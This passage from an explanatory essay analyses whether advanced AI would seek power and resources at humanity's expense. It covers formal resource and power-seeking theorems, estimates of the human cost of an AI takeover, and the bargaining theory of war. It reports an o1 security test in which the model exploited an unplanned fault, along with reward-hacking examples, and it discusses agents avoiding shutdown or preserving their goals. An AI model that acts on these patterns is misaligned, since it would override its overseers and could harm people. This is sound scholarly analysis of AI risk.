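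But they are safe only because h was already in the state the agent likes best. If the bits in h had all been 0s, an agent with a v of 0.75 would have burned them, since a 0 is worth nothing to it and the energy is useful. An agent with a v of 2 would have burned g instead and flipped every bit in h to a 1. If the people there depended on the 0s, the agent's interest in their region would not have helped them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that an agent with strong preferences about the region where humans live will rearrange it to suit itself. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this kind of interference, because flipping a bit yields no new resources.

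### How much the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes at least one action that yields new resources, which might be as modest as picking up a branch. Their summary, that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources" under very general assumptions, is much stronger than what the theorems prove.

Suppose the Bit Universe instead starts with three of the four bits in g already set to 1. The agent gets 3 if it spares h, but it can burn one bit in h to flip the last 0 in g and get 4, so Theorem 2 applies. The other three bits in h are useless to it, so some optimal plans burn them and others don't, and people who could live on three bits might survive. In the earlier version, the agent burned everything because it had four 0s to flip and only h could supply enough energy for all of them.

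The theorems also apply equally to taking resources by force and getting them in other ways. Buying timber from the owner of the wood yields new resources and can satisfy Theorem 2 just as well as stealing it, if the agent can spare the price. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this and expect an agent to trade as long as trade brings in more than force would.

The theorems also do not fully establish instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with many different goals. A free lunch in region i is compatible with every plan, so when one exists, Theorem 1 applies to any agent that is indifferent to the region, whatever else it wants. But the theorem shows only that taking the region's resources is among the agent's best options. Theorem 2 shows that taking them is necessary, but only for agents whose goals would benefit from the resources, and it does not show how common such goals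 are. To conclude that most advanced AI systems would pose a danger, one must also believe that nearly all of them could use more resources, which Omohundro and Bostrom had argued without mathematics.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Theorem 3 a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis and say that powerful AI systems are not necessarily dangerous. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of the work, adds that the resources must be worth more than what is used to extract them. It remains unproved that an agent that takes some resources would take enough to cause a catastrophe, and Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show this.

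### Whether abundance elsewhere would protect humanity

The physicist Frank Tipler, in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), thinks humans and AIs have no reason to fight because there is so much room in space. Humans can live only in a thin layer of air around one small planet, whereas machines could live almost anywhere. He expects AIs to "leave the Earth, and never look back", like the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley. He also expects them to be peaceful, because science depends on the free and non-violent exchange of ideas. That second claim is about what AIs would value, so it does not apply to an agent that is indifferent to people.

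The comparison with the Rift Valley is less reassuring than Tipler intended, because humans kept using the valley after they spread over the rest of the planet. Kenya now gets much of its electricity from the heat underneath it. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take other planets apart, and if they did, they would have a use for Earth's material too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that showing there is more energy elsewhere isn't enough. Suppose the asteroids are worth 1,000 to an agent, the Earth is worth 1, and stripping the Earth uses resources worth 0.2. The agent gets 1,000 if it takes only the asteroids and 1,000.8 if it takes both. The asteroids contribute the same amount either way, so they give the agent no reason to leave the Earth alone.

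An agent that could build more machines could send some to the asteroids and others to the Earth. A billionaire, by contrast, can't be in two places at once, so she may not stop to pick up a coin when her time is worth more. The agent's work on the asteroids would protect people only while machines were scarce, and even then, an agent that started with the richest sites might reach the Earth later.

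Benson-Tilsen and Soares think an indifferent agent would find the Earth's resources worth taking. Using figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, they estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it contains around 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy. The living matter therefore holds only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent could burn it for a one-time gain, but would eventually collect more energy by covering the land with solar panels. The panels would block the light that people's crops need, even if the agent burned nothing.

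Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who expects an agent to leave the Earth alone must show that stripping it would take more resources than it yields. But their own model also allows an agent to spare a region because it has no use for more energy. If the version of the Bit Universe in which g has four 0s also had a third region, f, with four bits of weight 0 and no inhabitants, the agent could burn f, flip every bit in g and get 4 without touching h. It would lose nothing by burning h, but it would have no use for the energy. Since u and B are both 4, Theorem 2 no longer applies, and sparing h is as good for the agent as burning it. Very little concern for people would then be enough to save them. If the bits in h are 1s and the agent values each at 0.001, sparing them gives 4.004 and burning them gives 4.

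Now suppose that g has eight 0s instead of four. If the agent burns only f, it has enough energy for four flips and must burn two bits in g to make two more, so it ends with six 1s. If it also burns h, where others live, it ends with eight. The agent therefore has a reason to burn h, even though the uninhabited region is as large as before.

Tipler is therefore right if there is enough elsewhere to satisfy everything the agent wants, but not if the agent can always use more. He gives no reason to expect a limit to what it can use. The uses Bostrom describes, such as backup copies, defences and endless checking, are reasons to doubt that there is one, at least for an agent that can acquire resources with almost no effort. The theorems can't show whether there is a limit, because the usefulness of the extra resources is one of their premises.

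### Testing the model's assumptions

The agent in the model always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system could do this, since it would have to be more or less omniscient. They still expect that a powerful enough approximation of such an agent would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. That is a reasonable guess about a very capable AI, but the model doesn't show how capable the AI would have to be. Heylighen's doubts about whether an agent could plan around every obstacle concern the same point.

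An agent might also settle for a plan that is good enough, an idea that Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. In the two-region Bit Universe, an agent that is satisfied with a utility of 2 can spare h, but it can also burn h, since a utility of 4 satisfies it too. It doesn't need to harm anyone, but because it has no reason to avoid harm, what it does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one reliable way to get a good enough result is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without restraint.

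The model also simplifies by dividing the world into independent regions, which affect each other only through the agent's resources. Real places aren't separated this way. If the people in a town stopped running its power station, a data centre next door would lose power whatever the agent did inside it. The model can represent this only by treating the electricity as a resource that the agent receives from the town. Adding up utilities region by region also rules out some goals. For example, an agent that wanted two statues in different regions to match would not be indifferent to either region, but it wouldn't want either region to be in any particular state.

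A "cheap lunch" leaves the agent with everything it had before plus something extra, but real choices often involve trade-offs. A company that seizes a competitor's factory gains machines but may lose its own customers, so it isn't obvious whether it becomes more powerful. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that the claim may not predict much because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

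The model also has no risk, since every action has one known result. We can add risk to the two-region Bit Universe by giving an attempt to burn h a probability p of success. If the attempt fails, the people there destroy the agent, which then gets nothing. The attempt is worth 4p on average and sparing h is worth 2, so the agent attacks only if p is above 0.5. But if a failed attempt does the agent no harm and it can still burn g afterward, it should try even if the chance of success is tiny. People are therefore much safer if they can make failure harmful to the agent than if they can only make success unlikely.

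The second kind of defence is hard to represent in the original model because the agent is outside the universe and none of the regions contains its hardware. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say one could add a rule under which the agent loses its powers when certain regions enter certain states, but they find this rather artificial. The agent therefore does not risk its own survival by taking resources, and the theorems hold without any self-preference in the usual sense. A real agent that valued its survival would have another reason to want resources, but also a reason to avoid a dangerous fight over them.

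The model also ignores delay, because only the final state counts. A robot that has to deliver coffee this afternoon gains nothing from a solar farm that will pay for itself in two years. Bostrom considers agents that care less about the distant future and argues that they might still expand forever. If an agent launches a probe in a million years, the resources it uses and the benefit it gains are both far in the future, so it discounts both by about the same factor. This argument works if the benefit comes soon after the launch. If an agent discounts the future by 5% a year and a probe takes 50 years to return three times the resources used to send it, the return is worth only 0.23 times as much as those resources at the time of launch, so the agent should not send the probe.

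The most serious omission is other agents that can respond. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model can include them only if the agent can predict the results of its actions in regions where others live. People are then a predictable part of the environment. They can make it harder to get resources out of their own region, or destroy equipment that the agent brings in. But they can't strike back anywhere else, because every other region changes only through what the agent does there, and nobody else can affect the resources it holds in reserve. The model can't represent a government that answers an attack on its farmland by bombing the attacker's power stations. It therefore leaves out the fear of retaliation that Hobbes thought would incline people to peace, and including retaliation can reverse the result. If the people in h could burn every bit in g in reply, an agent that stripped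 their region would end up with nothing, and it would do better to leave them alone and settle for 2.

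## How much it would take, and whether it would leave enough

An agent can want more resources without wanting all of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems leave open how much it would take, and people who could survive a small loss might not survive a total one. Thorstad argues that writers on AI risk often pass over this difference. He separates three claims:

1. Certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals.
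2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

People use "instrumental convergence" for both of the first two, but an existential catastrophe follows only from the last. Thorstad thinks none of the leading arguments establishes the last.

### Why people who want money don't rob banks

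Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and won't give these up for a large gain. Most people want a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't find the idea attractive. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will be different therefore has to show that these systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's ruin in exchange for power.

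In the taking condition, C is the cost of taking and w is the weight an agent gives to others' losses. If a man could rob someone and get away with it, his C would be close to zero, and only w would stop him. His example doesn't show that an agent without scruples would hold back, but anyone who argues that a powerful AI would take from others has to explain why its w would be so low.

The usual explanation is that its goals would be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to give far too little weight to humanity's loss of control, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that loss. Researchers have many examples of goals going wrong. One program was rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.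 Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these are very simple systems, and their mistakes are far too small to support the catastrophic claim.

Thorstad also expects systems that learn from vast amounts of text to make fewer such mistakes. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it rejected the plan and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

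This is weak evidence about behaviour, because a fraudster can also explain why fraud is wrong. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes a security test in which a later OpenAI model, o1, had to break into a piece of software, but a fault kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a second fault that let it start the software itself, and made the software print the answer. The test shows that a model can go well beyond what its testers planned for when it can't complete a task in the ordinary way. Since o1 harmed nobody, the test doesn't show that an AI would ruin anyone to finish a task.

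Yudkowsky also doubts that unambitious people are good evidence. Nobody has ever credibly offered them the universe, so their quiet lives don't show that they would turn it down. This is a fair answer to the observation that few people seek world domination, but it is less effective against the bank example, in which the robber is sure to escape.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But states also hold back because conquest is expensive and dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much of their restraint comes from concern for others.

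### Counting possible goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace such comparisons with a proof. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, with later rewards usually counting for less. A state gives the agent more power the higher the rewards it can expect from there on, averaged over the goals it might have. To work out what holds for "most" goals, they assign rewards to the states and shuffle them in every possible way. Suppose one choice leads to a set of futures that includes a copy of every future another choice offers. If the agent can reach those futures in no other way, the first choice is best under at least as many shuffles as the second.

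Shutdown does badly in this count because it is a single state that the agent never leaves. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could stay forever, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them and a place in the room gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the shuffled goals favour staying on.

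Turner and colleagues conjectured from their results that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for this step. Avoiding shutdown does not in itself take resources from anyone. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving whales.

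He also describes an alternative to shutdown called Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, Dreamland contains the best outcome in three quarters of all shuffles. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and count sheep forever, and designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer shows that they would avoid it.

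Many of the shuffled goals may also never have been likely. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swap the values he places on those two acts, we get a man who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that man. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most shuffles make a crime his top choice, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

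This objection seems right. A system's developers make some goals much more likely than others, and the count ignores their influence. The dispute is then about which goals training will produce, and the theorem doesn't help settle that. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligence with far from perfect moral learning would still conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. But it could reach that conclusion and not care about acting morally. Bostrom holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

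A better theorem may be hard to find. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what a model would have to include to test the arguments for it. People in the model would have to be able to die out, which rules out the room and Dreamland because they contain no people. The agent would have to be able to dismantle almost anything and have at least one possible way round any restraints, such as copying itself or acting through other agents. Yet the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to work out the agent's best strategy. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that such a model would be too complicated to solve, so the danger might be real even if current methods can't show it.

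### Agents whose goals are random

Gallow also begins from ignorance about an AI's goals, but he works with probabilities. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices this makes more likely. Like Thorstad, he insists that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take.

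If Sia has just two options, Gallow proves that she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would make her rich. But with more options or a series of decisions, he finds that she tends to leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and make choices that allow more choices later. For example, suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first only if it is her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

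Her tendency to keep her desires has a similar cause. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b, but if she changes her desires now, her new self will certainly choose a. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that she keeps her desires. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even this concession in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

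Gallow denies that these tendencies amount to a general drive for survival or resources. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can either end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because roulette may lead to more choices. Gallow also denies that the tendencies make human extinction likely. People force decisions on an agent, so a world without them might offer fewer choices, and an attempt to kill everyone could leave a great deal to chance. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be improbable, just as someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034 but probably won't say either.

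Gallow's results depend heavily on what he means by random desires. He assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one possible world tells us nothing about how much she likes another. If she were a chair maker, it would be a coin toss whether she preferred eight chairs to five, and another whether she preferred nine to eight. But a company that trains an AI to make chairs will want one that prefers more chairs to fewer, and timber would help that AI make them. Gallow has a good answer to anyone who predicts catastrophe without knowing anything about what an AI will want, but he doesn't refute predictions based on how developers train their systems. He himself calls for more empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

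Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He assumes only that the agent has some preferences, that we have no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, and that we can't rule out any goal. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities of outcomes. Suppose an agent can choose between outcomes A and B in one position, and between A, B and C in another. There is a one-in-three chance that C is its favourite, in which case it prefers the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, it picks the more powerful position two times in three.

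Some kinds of power are useful to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A poor agent can give whichever one it likes best a 50% chance, and a rich agent can give it a 90% chance, with the rest split equally between the other two. Whatever the agent wants, it does better by being rich. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, it would even accept up to a 44% risk of ending with nothing in order to become rich, since 56% of 0.9 is slightly more than 0.5. Tarsney uses this willingness to take risks to answer Gallow's complaint that such results are trivial. He thinks such results give some support to the claims that survival, information and, under more idealised assumptions, money and energy are useful to most agents.

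But he also proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one of them to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that only wants one outcome prefers the second. Unless we know something about the agent's goal, we can't say which position it would consider more powerful.

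This difficulty mostly disappears if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Tarsney expects most agents to find that tempting, unless they can already expect something very good without it or the downsides of seeking it are very large. In a world of many powerful rivals, he thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value.

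Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. One person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is true, but most of the danger then depends on how much power it would seek and how much others would lose as a result.

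### Satiable and insatiable goals

Whether an agent already expects something very good without more power depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it. Suppose it has one unit of resources and could grow to a billion. If its goal is linear, every unit is worth the same, and its utility is x, the number of units it has. If its goal is logarithmic, its utility is ln x, so every doubling adds about 0.69. If a million units satisfy its goal completely, anything beyond that is worth nothing to it. The table shows what the agent loses under each goal if it grows to a billion units and then gives up 0.1% of them.

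| Goal | Gain from growing to a billion | Loss from giving up 0.1% | Loss as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | About 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | 20.7 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| Satisfied by a million units | About 1 million | 0 | 0 |

The share is the fairest comparison, because the agents measure utility on different scales. By this measure, the logarithmic agent loses about a twentieth as much as the linear one when it gives up 0.1%. But it still loses something, so if it is completely indifferent to others, it won't give up even 0.1% for their sake. Only an agent with a satiable goal can give up the 0.1% without losing anything.

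A logarithmic goal matters much more when taking is risky. Suppose the agent can agree to split the billion units equally or fight for all of them, and keeps only its one original unit if it loses. Half a billion units are worth 20.03 to the logarithmic agent and the whole billion is worth 20.72, so it fights only if its chance of winning is above 96.7%, while the linear agent fights if its chance is above 50%.

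In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, K. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, says he expects advanced AI to increase the available resources so much that groups with very different aims could all get most of what they want. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If the groups' utility rises roughly with the logarithm of their resources, even a modest share of the new wealth gives them most of the possible gain, and seizing the rest adds little. They therefore have a strong reason to share, since a fight over the small remaining gain would put the large one at risk.

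The argument works best for groups that can seriously hurt each other. If the agent above were certain to win, it would fight for the second half billion even with a logarithmic goal, because 20.72 is more than 20.03. Sharing also wouldn't satisfy a group that wants to have more than everyone else, or one with a linear goal. Even groups that all prefer a deal have to trust that it will last.

Developers might therefore try to give AI systems what they want while doing so still takes few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this for systems with modest unintended wishes, such as a wish for developers to reinforce their behaviour. But it warns that such systems are still at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that wants a small reward every day has a reason to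 make sure that nobody can stop the rewards, which could take far more resources than the rewards themselves.

Yudkowsky doubts that every powerful AI would have goals that can be fully satisfied. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wishes, there is probably at least one that a little more energy would always help fulfill. That wish alone would give the AI a reason to collect all the Sun's light, even if the other 99 were easy to satisfy. He adds that companies wouldn't stop at a modest AI anyway. If OpenAI built one that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

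He also thinks that training an AI to solve harder problems makes it more tenacious by default. The chess program Stockfish has no passion for winning, but it fights for every pawn because that is part of playing chess well. But an AI can be tenacious within a task without having an insatiable goal. Stockfish never tries to get more electricity, and a second answer to its security test would have gained o1 nothing. An AI that could work for years on curing cancer would need to be tenacious, but how much of the world it would try to take depends on whether its goal can ever be completed.

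### The price of sparing humanity

Even an agent that could always use more resources might leave people alone if that meant giving up almost nothing. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and still capture almost all the energy.

Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he would have to want to, and his wealth is no reason to expect that he does. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live could spare the energy even in a much smaller solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

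In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who also worked on the region model, likewise concludes that an AI truly indifferent to humanity and other sentient life would destroy everything that lives on Earth. With w at zero, this follows if killing brings the AI any gain and has negligible downsides.

People might not be able to buy the sunlight they need from an AI. By the principle of comparative advantage, a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it is least bad at. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't guarantee anyone enough to live on. When cars arrived, horses could still do some work, but it wasn't always worth as much as their hay, and some were sent to glue factories. To keep their $77 worth of sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to make something worth more to the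 AI than whatever the AI could make with the same light.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, guessed that killing people would get an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources. But an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. Keeping the Earth livable might slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Christiano was disputing the view that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill billions of people, but he still put the chance at something like 50%.

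Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that an AI's industrial expansion would drive humans extinct if the AI had no motive to keep them alive. But he thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He considers this delay a bigger loss to the AI than the resources people would use.

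Part of this delay would come from waste heat. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, and people now use about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of energy. If an AI used 600 times as much on Earth, for example from nuclear fusion, the extra heat would equal about a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. The planet would have to warm by roughly 6°C to radiate it away, even with no change in greenhouse gases. The AI could avoid this by building its factories in space, but it might have to work slowly on Earth until they were ready.

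How much an AI would lose from a month's delay depends greatly on how much it discounts the future. If it expects to use its resources at a steady rate for 10 billion years and values every year equally, it loses about eight trillionths of the total value. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, it loses 0.4%, about 500 million times as much. It could lose still more if it is racing another AI.

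Survivors might also attack the AI or build a second one to compete with it. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt's picture on the grounds that people would fight back rather than passively let industry kill them. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Suppose that leaving people alive carried a one-in-a-million risk of the AI losing half of its resources. Its expected loss from sparing them would then be one part in two million, over 1,000 times what it would lose by leaving them the sunlight. The table lists these illustrative losses together.

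| Cost of sparing humanity | Share of the AI's total prospects |
|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| A month's delay, if the AI is patient | 8 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| A month's delay, if it discounts by 5% a year | 4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing half | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |

The risk that survivors pose to an AI shrinks as its lead grows. If it could easily disarm people completely, it would have no need to kill them for safety. Sparing people is riskiest for an AI that could wipe them out but couldn't safely ignore them.

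### Whether slight care would be enough

If the AI gives people any weight at all, it matters how much it would lose by sparing them. Let k be the value it places on humanity's survival, as a share of the value it places on everything it could otherwise have. It spares people if k is greater than the share it would lose by doing so. If k is one in a million, it would leave the sunlight, because that loss is over 2,000 times smaller than k. It would also accept the risk from survivors, though only just. But it wouldn't accept a month's delay if it discounted by 5% a year, because that loss would be about 4,000 times larger than k.

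Christiano thinks AI systems will plausibly be at least somewhat "nice", in the way humans are somewhat nice to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*, a LessWrong discussion that describes the question as unresolved. Systems that learn from human writing might well pick up some of that concern. But the comparison is only partly comforting, because people set aside nature reserves and also slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year. One commenter calls a "sliver of kindness" far too weak a basis for predicting how AI would treat people. The commenter asks how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat, and most people would say one, even though most care about dogs.

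The family in that example eats the dog because the stakes are high, and wouldn't if it had plenty of food. Greenblatt and Christiano argue that the stakes would be low for a vastly richer AI. So it matters whether people are in the AI's way while it is still short of something, as they might be early in its expansion. An AI with a low k could do so much harm in those months that nobody would be left to benefit when it became generous later.

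Another objection, raised in the LessWrong comment *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, is that an AI that cares slightly about something won't necessarily give it a slight share of its resources. An AI that cares a little about each of a thousand things doesn't have to give each a thousandth of what it owns. If its goals are linear, it does best by putting each unit of resources where that unit achieves the most, so things it cares about less may get nothing. A reply in the same exchange again draws a comparison with people, arguing that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to produce as much good as possible, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reply describes this kindness as natural but not guaranteed.

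The objection and the reply concern different kinds of care. An AI that wants the people who now exist to go on living can keep them alive with little energy, and no other use of that energy would satisfy this want. But if the AI values contented minds in general, it might not want to keep those people at all. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 200,000 times as many minds as there are people, at 100 watts each, so even slight care of this kind would be a reason to replace people.

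The AI might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that mass is useful for making computers. An AI that cared only slightly about humanity wouldn't leave the Sun whole for our sake, because it would have to give up nearly all the mass nearby. But if it cared only that people had light, it could take the Sun apart and shine a lamp on the Earth instead. Fusing about four trillionths of the Sun's mass would power a perfectly efficient lamp for a billion years.

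## Why rivals may fight instead of sharing or trading

People who can threaten to retaliate against an agent, or offer it something it wants in trade, don't have to rely on its kindness. Because fighting harms both sides, two sensible rivals should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. Wars still happen, and political scientists' explanations for them apply to any two agents that need the same thing and have no police force above them.

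### Attacking out of fear

Hobbes gives three causes of quarrel. Competition makes men attack for gain, distrust makes them attack for safety, and the desire for reputation makes them attack over trifles such as a smile. Distrust can make people fight even when they want nothing from each other. According to Hobbes, some men enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would be content with what they have, but they would not last long against such men if they only defended themselves, so they attack too.

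Suppose two castaways share an island that has plenty of food, and each has a knife. Each values living in peace at 10, killing the other in his sleep at 6, a fight in which both attack at 3, and his own death at 0. If q is the chance that the other man attacks, keeping the peace is worth 10(1 − q) and attacking is worth 6(1 − q) + 3q. Because each would hate to be a murderer, attacking is better only when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If killing bothered them so little that they valued it at 9.9, they would attack once q passed about 3%. An agent that is nearly indifferent to others is therefore quicker to attack out of fear, even when they have nothing it needs.

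Each castaway may also worry about what the other suspects. If he thinks the other man sees more than a 3% risk of being attacked, he should expect that man to attack, and so should strike first. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks it far-fetched that two states would go to war in this way, because if both really prefer peace they can talk. He also considers a harder case, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Talking doesn't help them, because a gunslinger who meant to shoot would make the same promises as one who didn't.

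The political scientist Robert Jervis described a slower process in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make its neighbours less safe. If one country buys tanks to guard its border, its neighbour sees that they could also cross the border and buys some of its own. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Few neighbours feel threatened by a wall, for example. The danger is greatest when striking first is a big advantage and nobody can tell from a state's weapons how it plans to use them.

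According to AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, rivals race partly because they are unsure who will win, so knowing who is ahead can give them less reason to keep racing.

Fearon doesn't think the security dilemma alone explains wars. If the first country foresaw that its tanks would provoke a war it didn't want, it could have bought fewer. If it didn't foresee this, it made a mistake, and we still need to know why the two governments couldn't clear it up by talking.

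### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) describes an extreme case of fear between strangers. One character starts from the axioms that every civilisation's first need is to survive, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. He adds that civilisations are too far apart to be sure of each other's intentions, and that technology can advance so suddenly that a harmless neighbour becomes deadly before the two have exchanged many messages. He concludes that the universe is like a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom stays quiet and shoots anyone he notices.

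This is fiction, but we can test the reasoning. A hunter who cares only about his own survival shoots if the chance that a neighbour, left alone, would one day destroy him is greater than the chance that shooting gets him destroyed, either because survivors retaliate or because a third hunter sees the flash. In the novel, advanced civilisations can destroy a star from very far off with little risk of revealing themselves, so even a 1% chance that the neighbour would destroy him is enough reason to shoot. If the victims had hidden colonies that could shoot back, the risk from shooting might be 5%, and a hunter facing the same 1% threat would do better to stay quiet.

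The axiom about growth is also weaker than it looks. If the human population grew by 1% a year, human bodies would contain more atoms than the observable universe in under 10,000 years. Growth would have to slow long before then, because nobody can reach new matter faster than light. A civilisation would therefore have to live within limits even if it had no neighbours.

Unlike Liu's hunters, rivals on Earth can talk in real time, watch each other's factories, and expect the victim's allies to find out who attacked. Liu's assumption about sudden advances applies best to them, because a neighbour who is weak now may be strong in ten years, however well you know him.

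### A deal that both sides prefer

Fearon's main contribution was to ask why rivals who know that war is costly don't agree on its likely result in advance and skip the fighting. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a piece of land. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.7, and fighting costs each side 0.1. War is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A prefers any share above 0.6 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.2, so both prefer peace if A gets between 0.6 and 0.8. If A gets 0.7, each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought.

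More generally, let p be A's chance of winning and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be what fighting costs each side. Both prefer peace to war if A's share is between

p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. In the example it is 0.2 wide, the total the two sides would lose by fighting. He assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the rivals can divide the prize as finely as they want.

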